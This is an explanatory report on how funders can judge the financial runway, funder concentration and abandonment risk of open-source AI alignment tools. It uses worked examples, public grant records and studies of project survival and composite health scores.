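CHAOSS also has a Funding Impact Measurement working group, which CHAOSScast's *Funding Impact Measurement Working Group* (2025) introduced as new in March 2025. The group helped turn the toolkit by Osborne and colleagues into a practitioner guide. Foster, who worked on both, explains the motive in Fast Wonder's *How OSPOs Can Measure the Impact of OSS Funding* (2026): the best way to keep getting money for open source from an organisation's leaders is to show them what it has achieved.

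The guide therefore focuses on the effects of past funding. CHAOSS advises funders to start from the grant's purpose, look for economic, social and technical effects over periods from under a year to more than three years, and combine repository data with interviews. According to Osborne and colleagues, relating grants to results requires the amount, the funding period, the number of developers paid and the objectives. The amount and funding period would also help show when a project's money will run out, but CHAOSS does not use them for that. The closest the toolkit comes is a question for funders about whether a grant has left a project relying too heavily on a single source.

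A separate CHAOSS guide covers research software. Fast Wonder's *Part 4* (2026) lists the guide's main metrics as the contributor absence factor, new contributors, project velocity and change requests, and describes external funding as optional, for when the figures are available. For a small tool that depends on short grants, funding may well be the most urgent of the five.

### Runway, concentration and gaps

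The three measures below are ordinary bookkeeping. CHAOSS doesn't define them, and their names and formulas are unofficial. The example is an invented interpretability library that has $60,000 from one foundation and $20,000 from another, and costs $8,000 a month to maintain.

**Runway** is the money already committed divided by the monthly cost of upkeep. The library has $80,000, so its runway is 10 months. Preparing a successor at TransformerLens took about half a year. If this library's maintainer intended to leave when the money ran out, and preparing a successor took as long, a funder would have about four months to notice, decide what to do and pay.

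Funders need to check whether money is committed. Next Generation Internet pays its small grants as recipients complete agreed milestones, so a project that falls behind may not receive all the money. A grant may also be restricted to one purpose. If the larger foundation were paying only for a new feature, the library would have $20,000 for upkeep, which would last 2.5 months.

A project's monthly cost is often harder to find than its income. A funder can ask for it, or estimate it from what maintainers earn elsewhere. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds work on critical open-source software, offers maintainers a fellowship of up to €78,000 a year, or €6,500 a month. Pay differs so much between countries and employers that this figure is only a starting point.

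Dividing a project's funds by its monthly spending can badly overstate how long it will last when an employer pays the maintainer. Suppose a university employs a library's developer, and the library's $80,000 in grants covers only hosting, at $500 a month. The calculation gives 160 months, or more than thirteen years, but the library could stall next term if the university gave the developer other duties.

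**Concentration** is the largest funder's share of the money, which here is 75 percent. A fuller version squares each funder's share and adds the squares, as economists do to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. The result is 1 for a single funder and falls towards 0 as the money spreads across more of them. For the library it is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. The two versions differ when the smaller funders vary in number:

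| How $80,000 is divided | Largest share | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 100% | 1.00 |
| $60,000 and $20,000 | 75% | 0.63 |
| $40,000 and $40,000 | 50% | 0.50 |
| $40,000 and four grants of $10,000 | 50% | 0.31 |

The largest share is the same in the last two rows, but the project with five funders has more people to turn to if one leaves. For a tool with only two or three funders, the largest share is easier to explain and leaves out little information.

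Concentrated funding matters most at renewal. If both foundations have already paid, the library keeps its ten months of funding even if the larger one loses interest, but it then has to replace three-quarters of its income. If the larger one can still cancel, the library could immediately drop to 2.5 months. Osborne and colleagues cite some evidence for having several funders. Among the 1,000 most downloaded packages in the Python and JavaScript ecosystems, projects with more funding sources tended to follow better security practices. This doesn't prove that extra funders improve security, because well-run projects may find it easier to attract funders.

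**The gap between grant periods** is the time from the end of one grant to the start of the next. If the $60,000 pays for work from 1 January at $8,000 a month, it runs out in mid-August. If the $20,000 grant then starts on 1 October, the maintainer has no pay for about six weeks, even though the runway formula gave ten months. Bridging the gap would cost $12,000, which a small donor could cover if someone told them about it in June.

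Projects can survive the end of a grant. In Germany's Prototype Fund, a public programme for small software projects, over half of recipients struggled to find further money to expand, yet roughly 60 percent continued development. A funding gap is therefore a reason to ask maintainers how they will manage, since some, like the Inspect contributor, will carry on unpaid for months.

### Public records and what they leave out

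Several philanthropic funders of AI safety work publish their grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million. In 2026 its managers decided to step back and close it, according to the fund's *Closing the LTFF*. EA Funds, its parent grant-making organisation, has started a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. Developers who relied on the old fund to renew a tool's grant now have to apply to a new team with somewhat different priorities.

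The successor will keep using the same public database. In April 2026, EA Funds' *Grants Database* listed 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025, and none yet from 2026. According to EA Funds, entries give the fund, the recipient, a summary of the project and the amount. This helps a funder estimate runway, but entries leave out the date on which the money runs out. Some grants are missing. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state in *April 2023* that 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grantees from January 2022 to April 2023, with $1.41 million between them, asked for their grants not to be reported publicly.

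Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the month, regrantor, project and amount of each grant, but not its end date. It omits gifts from other donors. Its entries for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, total $135,000 of the $238,000 that the project raised on Manifund.

Coefficient Giving, a much larger grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, publishes almost all of its grants and withholds a few for reasons of safety, political sensitivity or privacy (Open Philanthropy, *Our process for publishing grant pages*). It also leaves out many contracts, so a grant search could miss a substantial funder of a tool whose developers work under contract. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations by funding round. When any of these funders supports a whole organisation, the entry doesn't show how much of the money reaches one library, as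 with the $6,800 that SAELens shared with other Decode projects.

*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that merges the published data of major funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A funder can use it instead of searching each source separately. Soon after the launch, a reader noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although Coefficient Giving's own site listed newer ones. Foerster fixed the fault the same day, but it is a reason to check the original source before concluding that a project's funding has ended.

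A project's repository can include a funding file, which GitHub uses to display a Sponsor button, but the file contains only links to donation pages. Those pages vary in how much they disclose. For CHAOSS's GitHub Sponsors profile, Ecosyste.ms recorded two current sponsors and a minimum contribution of one dollar, which is not enough to calculate the total. CHAOSS's page on Open Collective, a site where groups collect and spend money in public, gives amounts and starting dates. The largest sum in its list of top contributors was $5,750, so the list cannot include CHAOSS's larger grant from the Sloan Foundation.

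The largest omission from philanthropic databases is salaried time. Osborne and colleagues describe companies as the biggest funders of open source, and many companies let staff contribute during working hours. The Linux Foundation's *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (2024) calls that investment opaque. The UK AI Security Institute's developers of Inspect, an alignment tool, draw government salaries, which no philanthropic database would contain.

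### Inspect Evals in the autumn of 2025

A funder can learn much more from a project's own accounts, as Inspect Evals shows. Arcadia Impact, which manages the project, appealed for $50,000 in September 2025. According to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, it expected £53,000 from the UK AI Security Institute for September to November but needed £90,000 to pay about three full-time staff. It had asked the institute to fund three, up from 1.5, but budget limits and a new requirement to include VAT in the contract left it with funding for the equivalent of 1.2.

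The project would cost £30,000 a month at the planned staffing, so the institute's contract alone would last 1.8 months, compared with the full three months at the reduced staffing. A funder who saw only the three-month figure could miss how much work the project was about to drop. According to the appeal, Arcadia had also often paid contractors from its own budget, a subsidy that appears in neither the contract nor the grant index.

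Three regrantors provided the money in October. Ryan Kidd and Neel Nanda gave about $20,000 each, and Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000. The $19,703 in Nanda's own list of donations was therefore about two-fifths of the total. Including this bridge funding, the institute supplied 59 percent of the quarter's budget. The sum of squared shares is 0.52 if Manifund counts as one source and 0.41 if the three regrantors count separately. The lower figure is appropriate only if the regrantors would make their next funding decisions independently.

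The project's responsiveness would have reassured anyone relying on the starter metrics. In statements the team collected for the appeal, one contributor said that reviews usually came within 24 hours, and another that five of his six pull requests were reviewed within three business days. But the team calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to meet its response targets more than 80 percent of the time, and it was on course to have fewer than 45. If the appeal failed, one of the two options the team described was to cut engineering, which would have nearly stopped most reviews and bug fixes. Time to first response would have risen only after contributors had begun to wait.

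The bridge funding covered staff until the end of November. Hobbhahn and Nanda both wrote that a larger funder should take over. Manifund's index, which runs to June 2026, lists no further grant to Inspect Evals, and a funder could not tell from the index whether the institute had renewed its contract.

### Low activity with money in the bank

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a useful comparison, although its tools are for estimation and forecasting, not alignment research infrastructure. The best known are Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, and Squiggle, a programming language for the same kind of work. In 2026, about seven years after starting QURI, its founder took an AI safety job at Google DeepMind and moved the institute into maintenance mode. It has no full-time employees and will not develop new software.

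QURI has enough committed money to pay for servers, software upkeep, legal work and bookkeeping for at least four years. A couple of part-time contractors remain. Guesstimate, Squiggle's website and one other service will stay online with security and dependency updates, and QURI will review outside contributions as time allows. It is formally closing two other services that had not worked for some time.

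A project in this state may look neglected on the starter metrics, with few commits, rare releases and slow replies, but its runway is at least 48 months, nearly five times the invented library's. The difference depends heavily on how much work the money has to cover. If the library stopped development and spent only $2,000 a month on upkeep, its $80,000 would last 40 months instead of 10. A funder comparing runways therefore needs to know what level of work each one assumes.

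The four years are QURI's own estimate of how long its money will last, and they don't account for whether anyone will have time to maintain its tools. Its founder, who remains president of the board, now has another job, so a serious fault might wait for a contractor even though there is money to fix it. This arrangement is reasonable for fairly simple tools that are cheap to run, but an interpretability library maintained this way would stay online while falling behind the models its users study.

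## Do the metrics predict which projects will be abandoned?

The metrics predict abandonment only to a limited extent, and mostly through commits. Steady commits early in a project's life predict better than chance, though not reliably, whether it will stay active. Researchers have hardly tested whether the four starter metrics predict abandonment.

Most of the published evidence consists of associations found by comparing surviving and abandoned projects in retrospect. A funder needs a forecast, which uses only the information available at the time and can later be checked against what happened. An association may be useless for forecasting. For example, abandoned projects might answer issues more slowly than surviving ones, but if replies slowed only after the maintainer left, they could not have been used to predict the departure.

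### How researchers decide that a project is abandoned

Studies differ on how long a project must go without commits before it counts as abandoned. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, used 180 days for 28 tools that test whether machine-learning models withstand hostile or unfamiliar input. These tools are closely related to alignment tools. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, used six months for 18,247 scientific projects. Coelho and Valente (2017) used one year in their study of why GitHub projects fail, and Miller and colleagues used two years for npm, the main index of JavaScript packages.

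*Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) tested how much the choice of cut-off matters. Under the six-month rule, 11,631 of the 18,247 scientific projects (64 percent) counted as abandoned. With a 36-month cut-off, 8,010 of the 18,030 projects with usable dates (44 percent) did. The status of about a fifth of the projects therefore depends on which of these cut-offs is used. With a one-month cut-off, all 18,030 counted as abandoned, so a cut-off that short can't separate abandoned projects from active ones.

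A short cut-off misclassifies some paused projects as abandoned, but a long one delays classification. Under a two-year rule, a tool that fell silent in October 2026 could not be classified as abandoned until October 2028. The main effects in the 2025 study kept the same direction at cut-offs of up to 24 months.

GitHub also lets owners archive a repository, which makes it read-only. Archiving is stronger evidence of abandonment than inactivity because it is a deliberate choice, but few owners do it. In *MALTA*, Panter and Eisty (2026) examined 11,047 packages from Debian, a version of Linux. Only 628 had archived repositories, while 6,703 showed little or no activity in their version histories. Only one of the 28 robustness tools was archived.

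### How often quiet projects come back

*Beyond the Grave* is the most detailed study of what happens after a project becomes inactive. In August 2023, 12,570 of the scientific projects met the six-month rule for abandonment. According to the paper's description of its method, 2,984 of them (24 percent) later had new commits. But its introduction describes the same 2,984 as recently active projects with an earlier long gap, so the 24 percent is uncertain.

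Seventy-five students then examined 750 of the revived projects, ten each, reading commits, issues and README files (a project's introductory page). Other students independently checked 690 of them. The sample was skewed towards well-known projects, with a median of 170 stars compared with 9 for all abandoned projects.

Just under 28 percent of the 750 projects recovered durably, meaning they had more than 100 commits after the gap and remained active. Another 32 percent resumed real work but did not sustain it. In 11.5 percent, the apparent revival consisted only of bot commits, or of five or fewer commits before activity stopped again. The students found no gap in 101 projects, so the six-month rule had wrongly labelled some projects dormant.

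If these proportions held for all the quiet projects, about one in fifteen would have made a lasting recovery within the study period. The true share is probably lower because the sample favoured popular projects. Six months of inactivity is a fairly good sign that a scientific project won't fully recover, though many show some later activity.

Among the 389 revived projects where the researchers could classify the people involved, the original contributors returned 2.7 times as often as newcomers took over. Of 48 projects that the researchers classed as rescues by a new contributor, 58 percent recovered and then declined, and 21 percent made a lasting recovery. They suggest that expertise in a scientific field may be hard to hand over along with the code. This gives funders a reason to contact an inactive tool's previous maintainer before looking for a replacement, although the projects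 that newcomers took over may have been in worse condition to begin with.

Projects with shorter gaps tended to do better. The median gap was three months among projects that recovered durably, six among those that recovered and then declined, and nine among those that never really recovered. However, 36 projects returned after long gaps, typically of more than a year, and all of them were active in April 2025.

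The students could find no clear reason in the records why work had stopped on 341 of the 649 projects with a gap. Of the other 308 projects, 156 had reached a planned milestone or stable release, 91 had lost a maintainer, and 29 had supported a paper or thesis that was now finished. Reaching a milestone is a less reassuring explanation for an interpretability library, because it has to keep up with new models.

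### How survival analysis works

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying how long something lasts when some cases haven't ended yet. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Software projects that are still active pose the same problem.

Of ten hypothetical tools, two are abandoned in their first year, so the share surviving that year is 8/10, or 0.8. Two others are only a year old, so their second-year outcome is unknown and the calculation leaves them out after the first year. Three of the remaining six are abandoned in their second year, so the share surviving that year is 0.5. The estimated chance of surviving both years is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Counting the two young tools as two-year survivors would give 5/10, or 0.5, which is too optimistic.

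This is the Kaplan–Meier method. If nᵢ projects are still under observation at time i and dᵢ of them stop, the estimated share surviving to time t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

The curve of S(t) falls from 1 towards 0. The area under it up to a chosen time limit is the average survival time within that limit.

To compare projects, researchers often use the Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the hazard, meaning the rate at which still-active projects stop. The model is

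h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where h₀(t) is the hazard for a baseline project, each x is a factor such as team size, and each β is the strength of that factor. The hazard ratio for a factor is exp(β). If 10 in 100 active projects would otherwise stop in a year, a hazard ratio of 0.8 lowers that to about 8, and a ratio of 1.5 raises it to about 15.

A small difference in hazard has only a gradual effect on how many projects survive. Under the model, the share of the comparison group still active at a given date is the baseline share raised to the power of the hazard ratio. With a hazard ratio of 0.8, 57 percent of the comparison group is still active when half of the baseline projects are.

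### The 18,247 scientific projects

Malviya Thakur and colleagues (2025) started with World of Code, an archive of about 131 million distinct projects. They kept projects with more than 300 commits, at least three authors, at least ten files, more than six consecutive months of activity, and a last commit after November 2018. They then used language models to identify scientific software from the README files and sort it into 13 fields and three layers: code for a single publication, tools for one scientific field, and infrastructure that several fields share.

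Within a 15-year limit, the projects survived for 6.44 years on average. Mathematics had the longest average, at 7.91 years, and computer science the shortest, at 5.74. Most alignment tools would probably belong in computer science or data science, but in a sample that people checked, the language models identified only 40 percent of the projects that the human raters put in computer science. Survival differed more between layers, averaging 3.94 years for publication code, 6.52 for tools for one field, and 7.44 for infrastructure.

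The table shows the main hazard ratios. The last column gives the result of the formula above when half of otherwise similar projects are still active.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | Still active when half of the comparison projects are |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, compared with publication code | 0.55 | 68% |
| More downstream dependents | 0.78 | 58% |
| More core authors | 0.80 | 57% |
| A core author with a US government email address | 0.86 | 55% |
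| README mentions a paper or funding | 0.90 | 54% |
| A core author with a .edu email address | 1.08 | 47% |
| Later starting year | 1.86 | 28% |

The hazard ratio of 0.80 for core authors applies to an increase of one in the logarithm of their number. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, that means about 2.7 times as many core authors. Going from one core author to two would then cut the hazard by about 14 percent, a modest return if a funder has to pay the second person's salary. The paper gives no unit for the starting year. A unit of one year is hard to believe, because a project begun five years later would then have about 22 times the hazard.

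The government and academic factors fit alignment tools poorly. The researchers looked for email addresses ending in .gov and .edu, which mostly identify American institutions. This method would have counted nnsight's developers at Northeastern University if they committed from university addresses, but probably not British civil servants working on Inspect, whose addresses end in .gov.uk. The academic effect is also small, so it is a weak predictor of whether a university team will keep maintaining a library.

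The researchers also compared the scientific projects with 36,494 others, matched by number of commits, number of authors and starting date. The scientific projects had a hazard ratio of 0.92, or about 8 percent less risk of abandonment at any given time. The researchers had expected the reverse, given scientific software's reputation for neglect. The two groups may still differ in ways the matching did not cover, such as their goals.

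### Why these ratios are weak warnings

The filters exclude many small tools. Owotogbe and colleagues list commits and contributors for 28 robustness tools, and only 11 have both more than 300 commits and at least three contributors. Three of the five tools that were still active, LLMart, ASTRA-RL and SecML-Malware, have too few commits. Young alignment tools are likely to fail the filters too, so the 6.44-year average describes projects that had already passed their most uncertain stage.

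The requirement for a commit after November 2018 also makes old projects look more durable than they were. A project that began in 2010 and stopped in 2013 isn't in the data, while any 2010 project that is in the data had already lasted more than eight years. A project that began in 2019 didn't have to last that long to be included. Unless the survival model corrects for this, it will exaggerate both the average survival time and the added risk of abandonment for projects that started later. The researchers suggest that the 1.86 may reflect a drastic change in open-source culture, but part of it could come from the commit requirement.

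The most serious problem for forecasting is the timing of the researchers' measurements. Suppose two projects each receive 20 commits a month. One stops after two years with 480 commits, and the other after eight years with 1,920. Across many such pairs, a survival model would associate more commits with longer survival, even though the projects have more commits because they lasted longer. A funder comparing the two projects in their second year would have seen no difference in their commit counts.

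The study defines its counts of commits, forks, core authors and downstream dependents as totals, with no time window. If the researchers took them at the end of the record, as the definitions suggest, the ratios of 0.70 for commits and 0.80 for core authors partly reflect age. The participation figures could have a similar bias, since each extra year gives students and government scientists another chance to join. The layer is safer evidence, because a library's purpose usually doesn't depend on its age.

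The core author count also differs from a contributor absence factor. The researchers counted authors whose commit totals were above the project's 80th percentile, which gives about a fifth of the authors however the work is divided. A library with ten authors has about two core authors, whether one person made 90 percent of the commits or the ten shared the work fairly evenly. The ratio of 0.80 is therefore evidence that larger teams last longer, but much weaker evidence about the concentration that CHAOSS's metric measures.

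### The robustness tools

The study by Owotogbe and colleagues is much smaller, but its 28 projects are closer to alignment tools. Universities built 22 of the 28, and 20 have an associated research paper. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived. CleverHans, a library for testing attacks on models, had the most stars, about 6,400, but was inactive. This supports Foster's warning that stars indicate little about a project's condition.

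The paper gives two medians for the time until a tool became inactive, 3.39 and 2.89 years. The gap is almost exactly 180 days, so the lower figure probably measures the time to the last commit and the higher one adds the waiting period. By either measure, a typical tool stayed active for around three years. The chance of remaining active for five years was 30 percent in one set of figures and about 26 percent in the other, but both are rough because very few tools were old enough to count towards the later years.

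Owotogbe and colleagues also compared 12 measures of activity between the active and inactive tools. Over the previous 24 months, the active tools had a median of 144 commits and seven contributors, and the inactive ones had a median of zero for both. After correction for multiple comparisons, six measures still differed clearly, including contributors, closed issues and merged pull requests. But the researchers had classified tools as active or inactive by their commits in the last 180 days of the same period, so the comparison can't show whether any of these measures could have predicted that a tool would become inactive.

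One of the 12 measures, the longest gap between commits, can easily mislead. It can't be calculated for a tool with fewer than two commits in the period, and the data recorded those cases as zero. A tool that nobody had touched for two years therefore received the value that would normally mean no gap. The researchers acknowledge this and interpret the measure cautiously, but someone reading a dashboard might not know that a zero can mean inactivity.

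The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the best-supported tool, had far more contributors, issues and pull requests than the other four active tools. IBM contributed it to the Linux Foundation's AI and data branch in 2020. Institutional support may have helped it last, but the Foundation is also more likely to accept projects that are already doing well.

### When the core developers leave

A low contributor absence factor matters only if losing one or two people does lasting damage. Avelino and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects. According to a 2026 summary by Malviya Thakur and colleagues, a substantial fraction were abandoned within a few years, but a fair number continued under new core developers. Panter and Eisty, citing the same study, say that 41 percent of successful projects attract replacements for core developers who leave. Their wording leaves it unclear whether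 the 41 percent is a share of all projects that lost their core developers. If it is, a funder who assumed that every such loss would end the project would be wrong about two times in five.

Popular projects have more users who could step in. A specialist library may have few people who understand both the code and the research, and *Beyond the Grave* reports poor results when newcomers attempt rescues. Recovery rates for popular projects therefore probably overstate how often alignment tools would recover.

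Some direct evidence supports the absence factor, also called the bus factor, as a predictor of abandonment. Panter and Eisty report that Xia and colleagues, who surveyed developers of archived projects, found that a low bus factor significantly predicted abandonment, and that other studies confirmed this. In the same survey, the two most common reasons for archiving a project were that alternatives had overtaken it and that it had developed into a successor. Before paying to revive an archived tool, a funder should therefore check whether its users have moved to an alternative or successor.

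Coelho and Valente surveyed the maintainers of 104 failed projects to find out why they had failed. *How Early Participation Determines Long-Term Sustained Activity in GitHub Projects?* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) cites their work for one major cause, that the core developers run out of time or interest and no new developers join. A repository can show that nobody new is joining, but it shows a loss of interest only once commits slow down, and a competitor's arrival is also hard to see there. These limits are reasons to talk to maintainers, as CHAOSS recommends.

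### Forecasts from early activity

Xiao and colleagues came closest to running the test a funder needs. They tried to use the first one, three or five months of activity in 290,255 GitHub projects, all started between 2012 and March 2019, to predict which would stay active for one or two years. A project counted as active if it had commits over the whole period and a median of at least one commit a month. By this definition, 42 percent stayed active for two years.

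The study trained a machine-learning model on 64 measures of each project's early life, such as the number of days with commits and the developers' past experience. It tested the model by cross-validation, dividing the projects into ten groups, training on nine and predicting the tenth, then repeating this until it had predicted every group.

The main accuracy measure reported is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen project that lasted above a randomly chosen one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across the settings, the AUC ranged from 0.65 with one month of data to 0.86 with five. With three months of data and a two-year target, it was 0.72.

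In that setting, 62 percent of the projects the model predicted would last did last (its precision), and it identified 52 percent of the projects that lasted (its recall). Among 1,000 such projects, 420 would last two years. The model would predict that about 352 would last and be right about 218 of them. Of the remaining 648, about 446, or 69 percent, would fail to last. Predicting that every project would fail would be right 58 percent of the time. The forecast adds information, but it isn't accurate enough to be the only basis for choosing which projects to help.

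Measures of steady effort were the best predictors, with an AUC of 0.67 alone. Projects with commits on many different days tended to last, while projects with most of their early commits in the first half of the period tended to be abandoned. Developers' previous experience had an AUC of 0.62, and their popularity was barely better than chance, at 0.55. On a separate set of 236 projects, measures of code quality and development process reached only 0.56, compared with 0.71 for the early activity measures.

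An uneven division of commits among developers was generally a good sign, which complicates the usual reading of the contributor absence factor. This may be because it indicated a highly capable lead developer with several helpers. It was more likely to be a bad sign when an organisation owned the project. A new library that depends on one person may therefore have an energetic founder who helps it survive its first two years. The founder's leaving later would be no less damaging, and the study didn't follow projects long enough to measure that damage.

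The accuracy figures may be somewhat optimistic for today's projects. The tenth group always came from the same years as the other nine, so the model was never tested on a later period than the one it was trained on. Over those years, the share of projects lasting two years fell from 48 percent for those that began in 2013 to 33 percent for those that began in early 2019. The sample also included only projects that had collected at least 57 commits, four pull requests, one issue, one fork and two stars by March 2021, a filter that nobody could have applied when the projects were three months old.

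A new alignment tool is similar in age to the projects in this study, but an established library is not, so a model trained on the first three months of new projects may not predict the eighth year of TransformerLens. Coelho and colleagues studied projects of other ages. In *Identifying Unmaintained Projects in GitHub* (2018), they trained machine-learning models on features of projects, their contributors and their owners to identify projects that would not be actively maintained. *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (2020) continued that work by measuring the level of maintenance. This approach could help find tools that are already in decline, but a funder who needs half a year to prepare a successor would have to see the decline before it was well under way.

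### Evidence on response time and release frequency

Few published studies test response time as a predictor. In the best large comparison, Panter and Eisty scored how maintainers handled pull requests over 18 months. Their score combined the share of requests closed or merged, the time that took, and the age of the requests still waiting. It separated active packages from declining ones with an AUC of 0.55, which is close to chance. A score based on the rate and recency of commits reached 0.80.

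The researchers' responsiveness score measures decisions, whereas CHAOSS's time to first response measures first replies. Maintainers who reply quickly but decide slowly would therefore score badly. The researchers also couldn't calculate the score for 44 percent of the packages, because nobody had sent them a pull request in 18 months. Small alignment tools may often have the same problem.

Both scores describe a package's present state and do not forecast its future. The researchers labelled packages as active or declining by their version histories, which partly reflect the same development work as the commits, so the 0.80 is probably too high. When they checked the commit score against repositories that owners had archived themselves, the AUC was 0.74. The paper reports the responsiveness score's AUC in that check as 0.55 in one place and 0.64 in another.

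Time to close an issue was a similarly weak predictor among the robustness tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox was active and the busiest of the tools, but it was also the slowest, averaging 173 days over 903 closed issues. Foolbox and CleverHans, both inactive, averaged 149 and 80 days. The other active tools were faster, but ASTRA-RL's average of less than an hour came from a single issue.

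Some evidence suggests slow replies matter indirectly. Panter and Eisty note that archived projects tend to have longer issue response times. According to *Beyond the Grave*, Steinmacher and colleagues found that maintainers' responsiveness was critical to whether newcomers stayed. But none of these studies measured replies at one date and then counted the projects that failed afterwards.

There is even less evidence on release frequency. Xiao and colleagues list the factors used in nine earlier studies that modelled whether projects last, and only one of those studies, by Ghapanchi, includes release frequency. None includes time to first response, although factors such as defect removal overlap with it.

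Panter and Eisty show how a related measure can mislead. Developers often check whether their installed version of a package is behind the latest one. An abandoned package gets no newer versions, so it can look up to date. The longest gap between releases would show that releases had stopped.

### How well the evidence supports each metric

The table ranks the measures by how well these studies support them as warnings of abandonment. Steady commits come first, although they aren't one of the four starter metrics. Asparouhova argues for a similar view in *Methodologies for measuring project health*. She prefers measuring work done, such as commits and merged pull requests, to counting contributors, because many important projects have only one or two active maintainers. Her biggest concern is that measuring work done would penalise stable projects that need little work.

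| Measure | Best available evidence | Strength as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady commits | Forecasts on projects left out of training; AUC of 0.67 from this group of measures alone | Moderate, for new projects |
| Contributor absence factor | Xia and colleagues' finding that a low factor goes with abandonment; uneven work was often a good sign in new projects | Fair for exposure to a loss, weak for its timing |
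| Change request closure ratio | Active robustness tools closed more pull requests, but in the same period that defined them as active | Weak |
| Time to first response | No direct test; a related score barely separated active packages from declining ones | Weak |
| Release frequency | A factor in one of nine earlier studies | Almost untested |
| Elephant factor | Xiao and colleagues included the number of participants' organisations, but did not test how work was divided among employers | Untested |

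None of these studies tested whether the time left before a project's funding runs out predicts abandonment either. The nearest result is the hazard ratio of 0.90 for projects whose README mentioned a paper or funding, but such a mention doesn't show how much money a project had or when the money would run out.

Other metrics may perform better than their place in the table suggests, because metrics often rank low when nobody has run the right test. Repositories keep dated records, so the test would not be difficult to set up. A researcher could calculate the four starter metrics for each tool using only data from before January 2023, then check which tools were still receiving commits three years later. Most of the effort would go into removing bots and merging contributors' split identities. The small number of tools is a harder problem. Only five of the 28 robustness tools survived, so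 identifying one more survivor would raise a metric's measured detection rate by 20 percentage points. The researcher would need to include related scientific software to tell whether a metric's success was due to chance.

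## Can several metrics be combined into one reliable score?

Several groups have combined project metrics into a single score, but their published tests don't show that any of these scores can distinguish a project that is about to fail from a healthy one. A single score would still be useful to a funder with forty tools to consider and money for three, who could use it to rank the tools, set an alert for when a tool's score falls, and give a board a simple reason for the choice. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, similarly argue that a single score would help developers choose packages, because the evidence is otherwise scattered across several programs.

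To build a composite score, an analyst chooses the components, sets a target value for each, rescales them to a common range, assigns weights and adds up the results. Each step involves a judgement that readers can't see in the final number, and rescaling can introduce weights that nobody chose. For example, rOpenSci, which reviews research software written in the R programming language, has a package that turns CHAOSS's metrics models into scores. According to *Metrics models*, the package takes the logarithm of counts and of times in days, reverses the sign of any metric for which lower is better, and sums the results. A ratio can add at most 1 to the total, but a count of 1,000 adds 3 if the logarithm is base 10 or 6.9 if it is natural.

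### The Composite Stability Index

Destefanis, Bartolucci and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Repository Stability*, proposed the Composite Stability Index (CSI). The index draws on control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems correct themselves. In their view, a healthy project returns to normal after a disturbance, such as a spike in bug reports or the loss of a key contributor. Funders care about that kind of resilience, but the formula combines four measures of ordinary activity and doesn't identify disturbances or time the recovery from them.

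| Component | Calculation | Weight | Target | Scores above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit pattern | Standard deviation of daily commits, divided by their mean | 0.30 | 0.25 | Between 0 and 0.50 |
| Issue resolution | Share of issues closed, divided by one plus the mean days to resolve them | 0.25 | 0.40 | Between 0.30 and 0.50 |
| Pull request merging | Share of pull requests merged, divided by one plus the mean days of review | 0.25 | 0.50 | Between 0.40 and 0.60 |
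| Community engagement | Comments per open issue or pull request, multiplied by the share of users who were active | 0.20 | 0.35 | Between 0.25 and 0.45 |

If x is a project's value for a component, μ the target and σ the allowed deviation, the component's score is

φ = 1 − |x − μ| / σ

inside the band and zero outside it. The index is the weighted sum 0.3φ₁ + 0.25φ₂ + 0.25φ₃ + 0.2φ₄, and a project needs 0.7 to count as stable.

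Suppose a project has values of 0.30 for commits, 0.45 for issues, 0.52 for pull requests and 0.35 for engagement. Its component scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the index is 0.24 + 0.125 + 0.20 + 0.20, or 0.765, and the project passes. If its maintainers then get better at resolving issues and the issue value rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the issue component drops to zero, which lowers the index to 0.64 and makes the project fail.

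The commit component has the same flaw. A project with the same number of commits every day has a variation of 0, which is as far from the target as 0.50, so it scores zero.

Destefanis and colleagues call their thresholds "educated estimations" from experience and say that researchers still need to test them. For example, they allow a mean of 14 days to resolve an issue because many software teams plan their work in two-week cycles. They give commits a slightly higher weight because commits reflect development directly.

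### The test on 100 popular projects

In *An Empirical Validation of Open Source Repository Stability Metrics*, Adejumo and Johnson (2025) applied the index to 100 GitHub projects, each at least ten years old with more than 10,000 stars and 9,000 forks (copies that other users make). They excluded archived projects and teaching materials, and examined five years of activity. They revised the calculations after the original criteria gave poor results.

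| Criterion | Passed originally | Passed after revision | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit variation of at most 0.50 | 2 of 100 | 29 of 100 | Weekly instead of daily counts |
| Issue resolution rate of at least 0.30 | 0 of 90 | 22 of 90 | Median time; total limited to the five years |
| Pull request merge rate of at least 0.40 | 0 of 100 | 34 of 100 | Median time; total limited to the five years |
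| Engagement of at least 0.25 | 86 of 100 | Not revised | Nothing |

The other ten projects, including Django, Kafka and WordPress, had turned off GitHub's issue feature, so their issue component was zero. Under the original formula, every project scored zero on both issues and pull requests. None could score above 0.5, so all 100 would have failed the 0.7 test. Wrong thresholds are a much more likely explanation than instability in all this widely used software.

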